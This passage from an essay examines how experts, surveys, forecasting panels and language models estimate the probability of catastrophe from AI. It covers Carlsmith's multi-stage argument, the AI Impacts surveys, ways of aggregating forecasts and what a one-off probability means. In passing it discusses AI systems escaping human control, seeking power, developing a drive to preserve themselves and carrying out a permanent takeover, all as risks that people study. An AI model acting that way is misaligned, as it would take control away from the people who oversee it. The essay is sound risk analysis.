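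The standard example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination in 2016. Silver gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each of the last two, which implied that Trump would have at most a 25 per cent chance of the nomination after getting through the first four. When Trump did get through them, prediction markets put his chance at 74 per cent, as Yudkowsky wrote in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. A low forecast at the beginning may still have been reasonable, since Trump surprised many people. But in estimating the later stages, Silver probably pictured Trump as he seemed at the start, when he should have pictured a candidate who had just got through four stages in a row.

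The same mistake could easily affect estimates of AI risk. Suppose that a disaster needs three steps, and that someone gives each a 50 per cent chance because she can't tell whether alignment is hard. If it is hard, each step has a 90 per cent chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10 per cent chance. She thinks the two cases are equally likely. If she multiplies 50 per cent by itself three times, she gets 12.5 per cent. The correct answer is

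0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365, or 36.5 per cent.

This is almost three times as high. Once one step has happened, alignment is probably hard, so the chance of the next step is 82 per cent and the chance of the one after that is 89 per cent. Carlsmith's six numbers are supposed to include this adjustment, because he estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. But he admits that it may be hard to imagine properly what one would believe in that situation.

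Carlsmith lists two further ways his method could mislead. First, people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so each added step tends to lower the final estimate. One commenter on the reviews suggested being more suspicious of very low numbers in a chain than of very high ones, since giving a step 100 per cent has the same effect as leaving it out. Second, the catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps does not. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive to do so. For this reason, Carlsmith calls his result a lower bound.

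Soares argued that these problems had made Carlsmith's figure much too low. Someone who wants to sound reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50 per cent, which gives roughly 1.6 per cent with six steps and 12.5 per cent with three. Carlsmith got 5 per cent, which is between those figures, from both a six-step and a three-step version, and Soares suspected that the format had produced the number.

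To show how much the format can affect the result, he reversed the argument and listed three things that humanity might need to survive until 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy, and researchers who take it seriously and are competent. A person trying to be moderate might give these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent. Multiplying them gives a 22.5 per cent chance of survival and a 77.5 per cent chance of disaster. Each number looks as modest as Carlsmith's, but now survival, rather than catastrophe, depends on every condition being met.

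Carlsmith replied that humanity might not need all three. It might survive even if AI arrives within 20 years, and mediocre researchers might be able to solve the problem if it is easy. He thinks that claims differ in how many things they require to happen, and that a good breakdown shows how many. For example, the chance that somebody will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats him is tiny, and fear of committing a fallacy is no reason to raise the estimate. In his view the case for AI catastrophe requires at least two separate things, that AI arrives and that everybody dies as a result, and three is close to the minimum. Using fewer steps, or guessing the total probability directly, can hide how much has to go wrong. He also doubted that the routes to catastrophe his steps leave out make up as much as half of the risk.

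One way to test the objection is to compare the products of people's step estimates with the overall figures they would have given without multiplying. Garfinkel's numbers multiplied to 0.4 per cent, which surprised him because he had expected something closer to a couple of per cent. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to about 44 per cent, but he gave 65 per cent overall, partly because he was worried about this fallacy. The superforecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2 per cent, but they gave 1 per cent overall. Their case is weaker evidence, because each median can come from a different person, so the product need not match what any of them believes. In all three cases multiplying gave the lower number. That supports Soares's suspicion that the method pulls estimates down, but it doesn't show whether the higher numbers were closer to the truth.

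Soares also tried the six-step version himself and got 69 per cent, down from 77 per cent with three steps. That eight-point drop is small next to the 72 points between his three-step figure and Carlsmith's 5 per cent. Carlsmith's two versions agree, but he deliberately made them consistent, so their agreement is not much of a check. The objection is a good reason to think that 5 per cent was somewhat low even given Carlsmith's own beliefs. It can't explain most of the gap between him and Soares, which comes from their very different beliefs about AI.

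### Errors in the other direction

A detailed story can also push an estimate up, because people can mistake being able to picture something for its being likely. Someone who has just read forty pages on how an AI system could acquire money, followers and weapons can picture every step. If this effect added ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five steps, his total would go from 5 to 12 per cent.

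Carlsmith had a related doubt because his argument felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had thought of. He also noted that the people he talked to most about AI risk were his friends and colleagues, many of whom he knew because they were worried about it. He tried to allow for both problems in his numbers but said this was hard.

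Estimates that add up separate routes to disaster, as part of Christiano's 2023 breakdown does, are open to a version of the same fallacy. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing many routes and slightly overestimating each can inflate the total. If there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. At 1 per cent each, it is just under 10 per cent. Very few people can tell by introspection whether they believe something has a 1 or a 5 per cent chance, so a long list of routes deserves as much suspicion as a long list of steps.

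### Bengio's 20 per cent

People who give estimates in interviews often explain only part of their working. Bengio gave his 20 per cent estimate alongside a 50 per cent chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a better than even chance of a large-scale attack on humanity. The product of these last two figures is more than 25 per cent, so he appears to have made a mistake.

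But Bengio also thought that humanity might fight off such attacks, and put the chance of that at "maybe 50 per cent". With this third step, the total is somewhere between 12.5 and 25 per cent, depending on how far above one half the second number is. If it is 80 per cent, the total is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, or exactly 20 per cent.

Anyone who saw only the first two numbers would wrongly conclude that he couldn't multiply.

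He may not have reached 20 per cent by multiplying these steps. He said that he "got around, like, 20 per cent", and two of his three inputs were round halves, so he may have started with a feeling of about one in five and found steps that roughly agreed with it. The steps also don't quite match the conclusion, because the step for human-level AI has a ten-year deadline and the catastrophe has none. If AI took 15 years to reach human level and then caused a catastrophe, that would count towards his 20 per cent but not towards the product.

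His figure is also not comparable with Carlsmith's 5 per cent, which deliberately leaves out people who use AI to attack other people.

### The Compton constant

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that companies should calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, before they build superintelligence. It is named after Arthur Compton, one of the physicists in charge of the American atomic bomb project. Before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945, some of his colleagues worried that the explosion could start a runaway fusion reaction and set fire to the atmosphere. According to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, Compton said in a 1959 interview that he had approved the test after calculating that the odds of this were "slightly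 less" than one in three million.

Physicists could attempt that calculation because the danger depended on things they could measure or derive. A fusion reaction in the air can spread only if it releases energy faster than the hot gas loses it. They could use laboratory experiments and established theory to put limits on both rates, then check whether the reaction would still die out at the most dangerous values within those limits.

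Even then, somebody can leave something out. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion, and it added a great deal. Their mistake was like leaving a route to disaster off the list, and they made it despite having excellent theories and a decade of experience with nuclear weapons.

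Tegmark has made similar calculations and arrived at about 90 per cent. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him telling companies that it is "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". Asking them for a calculation is reasonable, but they have nothing like the physicists' measured rates to work from. Nobody knows how often a system much cleverer than its developers will end up with goals they didn't intend, or how often the developers would notice in time. A company would have to estimate those steps by judgement, as Carlsmith's reviewers did, and could in good faith arrive at 0.4 per cent or at 77. People might then trust the result as they would Compton's, even though it lacks the physics behind his.

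Tegmark also wants several companies to agree on one method, because he thinks a shared calculation would create political pressure for safety. This seems the more promising half of the proposal, if the companies publish their steps along with the total. A regulator could then see, for example, that a company's figure is low mainly because it expects its own tests to catch a misaligned system, and ask to see the tests.

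## Figures from surveys, forecasting panels and AI models

Carlsmith and his reviewers explained how they reached their estimates. Most of what journalists report as expert opinion comes instead from surveys, in which hundreds of people each give a number without being asked to explain it. The typical answer has ranged from under 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. Much of that variation comes from differences in who answered and in the exact questions.

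### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the largest of these surveys. In autumn 2023 it contacted people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in the past year, and 2,778 of them, or 15 per cent, took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions of the question about extinction. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the deadline. The organisers randomly assigned each participant one version.

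| Version | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The first two rows are consistent, because adding a deadline can only make an event less likely. The third row is inconsistent with the first. If humans die out because they can't control advanced AI, then advances in AI have caused human extinction, so the third event can't be more probable than the first. No respondent gave contradictory answers, because nobody answered both versions. But the groups were large and random, so the gap of three percentage points between their means is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern, with means of 15.7 and 20.5 per cent.

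The most likely explanation is that the third version specifies what goes wrong, an "inability to control" AI, whereas "future AI advances" leaves this open. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a similar effect when they asked one group about the chance of a deadly flood somewhere in North America and another about the chance of an earthquake in California causing one. The second group gave higher estimates, even though its event was narrower. The grammar of the AI question may also have led some people to take the inability to control AI as given and estimate only how likely it would then be to cause extinction. That conditional probability could well be higher.

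The medians exaggerate the effect, since the median doubled while the mean rose by only a fifth. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small group in the middle can move the median from one popular answer to the next. About 51 per cent of the people who saw the control version answered 10 per cent or more, which put the median at 10 per cent. For the other versions the share was between 41 and 50 per cent, which left the median at 5 per cent.

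The format of the answers matters too. Nearly everyone in the survey also answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines will exist, and divide 100 per cent among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The answers for "extremely bad" should have been higher than those on the general extinction question, because the assumption rules out the chance that nobody ever builds the machines, and the category can cover more than extinction. The median was again 5 per cent, but the mean was only 9 per cent. People may give the worst outcome a lower probability when they also have to assign probabilities to the good ones.

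The trend also depends on the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent, while the mean on the general extinction question rose from 15.7 to 16.2 per cent. A journalist could have cited the same survey to report either that researchers had become less worried or that they hadn't changed their minds.

Wording has a still larger effect on the dates researchers give, and any estimate of risk by a certain date depends on those. In 2023, researchers' combined forecast was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but an even chance that machines could do all human occupations only by 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to explain, because machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. For high-level machine intelligence, respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put an even chance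 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

Grace and colleagues accept that effects like these make the combined answer to any single question unreliable, and that their respondents are experts in AI with no known skill at forecasting. They still make the reasonable but modest claim that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

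AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that the group invited 19,874 researchers, of whom 10 per cent responded, and analysed 1,580 of the replies. The median on the general extinction question doubled to 10 per cent, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent, so opinion moved towards concern by less than the doubled median suggests. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

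This later survey's results were 21 months old when they appeared, so nobody can use them to judge how researchers reacted to the incidents of 2026. The survey also probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who are closest to the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals from which AI Impacts drew its list.

A researcher can give extinction a 10 per cent chance without it being their main worry. In the 2024 round, 83 per cent thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. It would be unfair to quote the 3 per cent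 as evidence that researchers dismiss the danger, or the 51 per cent as evidence that they are terrified, because people can consider a danger serious even if it isn't the first one that comes to mind.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in November, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, 34 per cent said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and another 34 per cent chose faster progress. Researchers may well have changed their minds since then, but the surveys also measured different things, since favouring a policy is not the same as being optimistic about a pace of progress. The newer result can't be converted into a p(doom) either, because one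 researcher might want to slow down at a 2 per cent risk while another might carry on at 20 per cent.

### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament took more of each person's time than a survey, which takes a few minutes. According to a post that Hadshar wrote with the Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and deliberation.

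IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI this century as about 3 per cent, but this was the experts' median. The superforecasters' median was roughly ten times lower, a gap that Kauk (2026) also notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Quoting one figure for the whole tournament hides this gap, which is its most interesting result. The gap was proportionally smaller for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives those medians as 12 per cent for the experts and 2 per cent for the superforecasters.

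The groups' views evidently did not converge despite months of debate. But many of the experts were not specialists in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that they came from various fields relevant to existential risk. The tournament also ended a month before ChatGPT was released, so both groups might answer differently now.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for two assumed rates of AI progress. Insider.gr, relaying a Bloomberg article, gives the medians without either assumption.

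| Median estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI experts, if progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' figure for 2100 is five times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Optimists and pessimists on the panel explained this in much the same way, saying that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. For readers who already expect a particular scenario, that row of the table is more useful than the unconditional 5 per cent, which includes the panel's uncertainty about how fast AI will improve.

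In the rapid scenario, the experts also estimated a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe this size from any cause by 2100. AI would account for about two-thirds of that risk, with nuclear war, natural pandemics and all other causes making up the rest.

The Institute also asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The superforecasters put the probability at 70 per cent and the experts at 62 per cent. The superforecasters expect accidents at least as much as the experts do, but they doubt that an accident will grow into a global catastrophe. Superforecasters had taken the same view when they answered questions about Carlsmith's steps.

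The panel's question is useful because it could be settled by counting deaths, but it leaves out part of what people fear. A permanent AI takeover that killed nobody would not count, even though it would be an existential catastrophe. The question might also cover an epidemic that a terrorist designed with AI, even if every AI system involved did exactly what its user wanted. The panel's 5 per cent and AI Impacts' 10 per cent are therefore answers to different questions.

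Experts gave a 12 per cent probability of a catastrophe of this size in the tournament and 5 per cent in the 2026 panel. The two groups were different people with different specialities, so the lower figure does not show that experts became less worried. The superforecasters' figure rose only slightly, from 2 to 2.4 per cent.

Other organisers use the word "catastrophic" for much smaller events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts told the MIT AI Risk Initiative there was a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years unless people introduced more safeguards. The Initiative's threshold was more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. The panel's estimate of 0.3 per cent by 2030 is much lower, but its threshold is about 800 million deaths.

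IDM describes what appears to be the same study. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their ratings. Anonymity lets a junior researcher disagree with a famous one without embarrassment. But as with Hinton's all-things-considered estimate, the final answers are no longer independent.

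### Who enters each field and who answers

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, surveyed the people due to attend. They asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" and 59 people agreed to make their answers public. The median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent. The lowest answer was 5 per cent, the same as the median answer AI researchers gave in 2023.

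The leaders didn't all have the same event in mind. One put the probability of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still shaped it. The AI Impacts questions also include the term "disempowerment", and AI researchers probably disagree about its meaning at least as much as the leaders do.

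The leaders have spent the most time on the question, but their figure also reflects who chooses to do this work and who stays in it. People take it up because they think the risk is high, and those who come to think it is low tend to leave. A survey of them is like a survey of clergy about the existence of God. Clergy have read more theology than most people, but hardly any of them joined to find out whether God exists. One critic of the summit survey guessed that the guests represented perhaps 30 per cent of the thinking in the field, and the organisers agreed that an event about existential risk selects for people with a particular outlook.

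Selection can also bias estimates downward. Students who conclude that AI research endangers everybody are less likely to make a career of it, although some do so hoping to make it safer. AI researchers' income and self-respect also depend on the work being worthwhile. A low median among them therefore deserves some discount too, but nobody knows how to calculate either discount.

Audience members are even more self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at an event at Harvard University, using a question adapted from AI Impacts' general one. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5 per cent, three times the AI researchers' mean.

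*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the self-selected audience first among the likely reasons for the difference in results, though the wording and format also differed slightly and more than two years had passed. People who think AI is harmless rarely attend an evening event about it destroying humanity.

Survey results also depend on who chooses to reply. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Christiano worked out how much this could matter. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, roughly 40 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or something similarly bad. That figure could arise even if only 18 per cent of the researchers invited were worried about the risk, provided they were three times as likely to reply as the others. For example, if 1,000 researchers were invited, and 30 per cent of the 180 who were worried and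 10 per cent of the other 820 replied, the organisers would receive 54 worried replies and 82 unworried ones, and would report that about 40 per cent of researchers were worried.

Nobody has shown that the real ratio is three to one. There is some reason to expect a bias in that direction, because Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher numbers, and such people may be more willing to answer a survey about it. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate its method because of misunderstandings. Even on Christiano's assumption, nearly one in five AI researchers would give a 10 per cent chance to an outcome on the scale of extinction.

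*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, of whom 111 replied. It asked how far they agreed with nine statements, and the answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, while the other saw advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks.

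The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. Among all the experts, 63 per cent had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the idea that power helps with most goals, which is central to Carlsmith's argument. Field takes the result as a sign that AI safety researchers should start by explaining their basic concepts.

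That might help, but the correlation could also arise because people who find an argument silly don't usually learn its vocabulary. Someone who thinks astrology is nonsense probably can't say what a trine is, and learning the word wouldn't change their mind. The sample also supports only limited conclusions about AI safety researchers, because it included only about ten, most of them from Field's own fellowship programme.

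The two sides were closer than their reputations suggest on whether catastrophic risks deserve researchers' concern. About 77 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about these risks, although 43 per cent also thought people overstate them. Many experts evidently think the danger is exaggerated but still worth working on.

### Estimates from AI models

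Some researchers now collect estimates from AI systems as well. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous. In it, AI systems forecast a range of disasters caused by AI, the smallest being the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. They estimate the probability that an AI-caused disaster will kill a tenth of the world's population at below 0.5 per cent by 2030 and below 5 per cent by 2050. Their estimate for a catastrophe of that size from any cause is 8.5 per cent by 2050.

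The smaller disasters are the most useful part of the design because some of them will probably happen within a few years. Researchers will then be able to check those forecasts, and may learn something about the larger disasters from the results. It is less clear how much the project adds to the human panels, because an AI system trained on human writing may largely repeat human forecasts.

Kauk tested language models much more widely and got a much higher figure. In November 2026 he gave AI Impacts' general extinction question, word for word, to 241 models from 33 developers, running it five times at each setting. The median estimate was 10.0 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Among the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90 per cent ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. In 88 per cent of the models' answers, loss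 of control over AI was the most likely cause.

The difference between Kauk's figures and those in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook is smaller than it appears, because Kauk's question has no deadline and includes permanent disempowerment, while the Outlook's forecasts cover deaths up to 2050.

The 241 similar answers are not strong evidence. Kauk warns that they are not independent judgements, because the models probably learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts, and because developers' choices in aligning the models also shape their answers. The explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18 per cent of cases. Treating the models' 10 per cent as additional evidence alongside the researchers' estimate would count the researchers twice.

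Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as models simply repeating what people have written. Models that cost more to use, which also tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate was 7.0 per cent at the lowest prices and 13.2 per cent at the highest. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates, but it raised the upper end of the ranges that models gave for the true figure. Kauk considers whether the estimates of more capable systems reflect some information about their own abilities, but says that his data don't show this. More expensive models may just have learned more from the writing of people who are worried about AI.

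The prompt could also have affected the models' estimates. Kauk asked them the same question the researchers were asked, but then described four ways AI might cause a catastrophe and asked which was the most likely. The researchers gave higher estimates when their question mentioned a cause, so listing four might have had the same effect on the models. Kauk used only one prompt, in English, and recommends trying others.

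### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts give probabilities of 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 70 per cent. Their mean is

(0.1 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 70) / 5 ≈ 17.2 per cent.

The median is the middle answer, 5 per cent. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, they turn each probability into odds, multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root:

(1/999 × 1/99 × 1/19 × 1/9 × 7/3)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0425.

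Converting these odds back into a probability gives 0.0425 / 1.0425, or about 4.1 per cent. All three calculations are correct, but the highest result is more than four times the lowest. The table shows what happens when one expert gives a different answer.

| Five answers (%) | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 70 | 17.2% | 5% | 4.1% |
| 0.1, 1, 5, 10, **95** | 22.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
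| 0.1, 1, **9**, 10, 70 | 18.0% | 9% | 4.6% |
| **0.001**, 1, 5, 10, 70 | 17.2% | 5% | 1.7% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answer. In the first row, one person supplies 70 of the 86.1 points, and none of the five believes anything close to the mean of 17 per cent. Similarly, a minority of very worried researchers pulled the mean in AI Impacts' 2023 survey up to three times the median.

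The median has the opposite fault, because it ignores how extreme the other answers are. It would stay at 5 per cent if the most worried expert moved from 70 per cent to near-certainty, or if the two least worried experts decided the risk was exactly zero.

The geometric mean of odds responds to ratios, so it changes a lot when an estimate falls from 0.1 to 0.001 per cent. As the last row shows, one expert who lowers an already tiny estimate can more than halve the group's figure, although differences between such small numbers are mostly guesswork. A single answer of zero makes the result zero, and at least one in twenty of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey answered zero or very close to it. Using this method on their answers would require replacing the zeros with some small number, and the result would depend heavily on the number chosen. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, uses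 the geometric mean of the probabilities rather than of their odds for some of its estimates of catastrophic risks. For the five experts in the first row, that would give 3.2 per cent.

The best way to summarize the estimates depends on why the experts disagree. If exactly one of the five is right, and each is equally likely to be, the chance of disaster is the mean of their estimates. If all five are making rough guesses at the same quantity, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean of odds makes more sense. Disagreement about AI risk probably comes from both differing theories and rough guessing. Kokotajlo and Thorstad hold different theories of what advanced AI will be like, while Carlsmith's own estimate varied with his mood.

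A person deciding whether to spend money on prevention has good reason to look at the mean, since a one in five chance that the most worried expert is right could justify a lot of spending. The median is a better guide to what a typical expert thinks. Neither number shows whether the experts broadly agree or have split into two camps, so it helps to also give the range of the middle half of the answers. Among the leaders at the February summit, that range was 14 to 50 per cent, which is more informative about opinion there than either the 25 or the 34.

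## What a probability means for an event that can happen only once

Averaging people's estimates makes sense only if each estimate means something, and some critics doubt that "a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone" does. AI will either kill everyone or it won't, and nobody can run the century a hundred times to count how often it does. This doubt is separate from the question of accuracy. Someone can accept that the figure is meaningful and still argue, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do, that it is too unreliable to guide policy. In the same way, people would understand a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of rain from someone who never looks at the sky, but they should not rely on it.

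### Counting cases

The Victorian logician John Venn held the frequency view, that every probability is just a proportion of cases, like the probabilities a car insurer uses.

The view gives odd results when there are few cases to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that a coin nobody ever tosses would have no defined probability of landing heads, and a coin tossed once would have a probability of either 0 or 1, even if it were fair. Humanity also provides only one case. If AI kills everyone, the frequency will be one out of one, and if it doesn't, the frequency will be zero out of one, so on this view the probability can't be 10 per cent.

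Some defenders of the view therefore define a probability as the proportion of trials that would have a given outcome if the trials went on forever. For AI, that means imagining an endless series of Earths. Somebody has to decide how the Earths may differ, and no experiment could show which choice is right. If they all match ours down to the last atom, perhaps they all end in the same way. If they share only the invention of computers, most of them may be too unlike ours to be relevant.

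The mathematician Richard von Mises, who developed a careful version of the frequency theory of probability, accepted that it does not apply to single cases. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", when it refers to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". He would presumably have said the same about the probability of one species going extinct.

Someone who rejects a 10 per cent estimate of the risk of human extinction because there are no past cases to count has no grounds for calling the risk negligible either, since that is also an estimate. The strict view that one-off events have no probability would also rule out giving odds on the 2020 American presidential election, and few people would accept that.

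### Willingness to bet

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by how a person would act on it. *The Next Swan* describes his example of a traveller at a crossroads, who will go further out of his way to check the route if he is less sure of it. Ramsey, and later the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, made the idea exact with bets. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If you would be equally happy to buy or sell the ticket at 30p, your probability of rain is 30 per cent. This gives a probability for a single day without counting how often it has rained on other days.

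But people can't choose their prices entirely freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who is 51 per cent sure that a statement is true and also 51 per cent sure that it is false. He would pay $1.02 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay him $1, so he would lose two cents either way. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and beliefs that expose a person to one are incoherent.

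Less obvious mistakes lead to the same result. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers gave a higher probability to one specific way AI could cause extinction than to AI causing extinction in any way. Someone could make the same mistake about an accident that people would survive. Suppose she gives a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause $100 billion of damage by 2030, and a 10 per cent chance that it will do so because its developers lose control of it. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for $10 that pays $100 if loss of control causes the damage, and buys one from her for $5 that pays $100 if AI causes the damage for any reason, which leaves her $5 down.

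| By 2030 | She receives | She pays out | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such accident | $0 | $0 | −$5 |
| An accident because developers lose control | $100 | $100 | −$5 |
| An accident for another reason | $0 | $100 | −$105 |

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, she could avoid the loss by refusing to bet. Most people also never meet such a bookmaker. Ramsey had a better reason for calling her beliefs faulty, which is that the choices of someone like her "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". She puts a higher price on part of a thing than on the whole because of how somebody described it.

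In 1955 two mathematicians independently proved the converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose odds obey the rules of probability. But those rules exclude very little. LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose figures are at opposite ends of the scale, are both coherent as long as each man's probabilities of catastrophe and of no catastrophe add up to 100 per cent. The betting account explains what they mean but gives no reason to prefer one figure to the other.

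### Betting on extinction

During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, though he would have had no way to collect. This is a problem for de Finetti's definition, because what people will pay for a ticket depends on whether they expect to be paid. According to one objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, the price measures the chance that both the event happens and the prize is paid. For human extinction, that chance is zero. The ticket is worthless to everybody, so a literal reading of the definition gives both Yudkowsky and LeCun a p(doom) of zero.

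One way round this is to pay the pessimist in advance. She receives £100 now and repays it with interest in ten years if anybody is still alive. Suppose the normal interest rate is 5 per cent a year, so that £100 grows to £163. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she will never have to repay, she should be willing to promise up to

163 / 0.9 ≈ £181.

That is an interest rate of about 6.1 per cent. A real lender could collect repayment, but the difference of 1.1 percentage points would be very weak evidence of her beliefs, since she might accept the higher rate because she needs a new boiler.

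It seems more natural to ask what the expert would pay to remove the danger. Ramsey thought every decision is in a sense a bet, and this one does not require anyone to collect winnings after extinction. But the amount measures her concern, which depends on how bad she thinks extinction would be as well as how likely she thinks it is. If she puts the chance at 10 per cent, an equally rich person who puts it at 1 per cent but considers extinction ten times as bad would pay the same.

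A comparison with an urn separates the two. Suppose she can choose between two futures. In one, AI develops as it otherwise would. In the other, AI brings the same benefits and is certain to be harmless, but somebody draws a ball at random from an urn of 100, and if the ball is marked, everyone dies in the same way as in an AI catastrophe. She would choose the urn if it held 5 marked balls and refuse it if it held 20. If it held 10, she would have no preference, so her probability of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent.

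Her opinion of extinction no longer affects the answer, because extinction is equally bad in both futures. Let p be her probability of extinction from AI, n the number of marked balls at which she is indifferent, and D and L the values she puts on everyone dying and everyone living. Then

p × D + (1 − p) × L = (n/100) × D + (1 − n/100) × L.

Unless she thinks D and L are equally good, the only solution is p = n/100.

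The urn comparison gives "10 per cent" a clear meaning for an event that can happen only once and would leave nobody alive to collect a prize, but it is much less useful for measuring what people believe. The choice is imaginary, so nobody can hold an expert to it, and she probably can't tell whether she would switch at 8 balls or at 12. A careful answer would also be an all-things-considered estimate, so Hinton's would reflect his 10 to 20 per cent rather than his higher independent impression.

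Another difference is that the number of marked balls is fixed before the draw, whereas people can still change the risk from AI. Most individuals could not shift that risk by even a hundredth of a percentage point, but the head of an AI company who says "25 per cent" is partly predicting her own decisions.

### What one number leaves out

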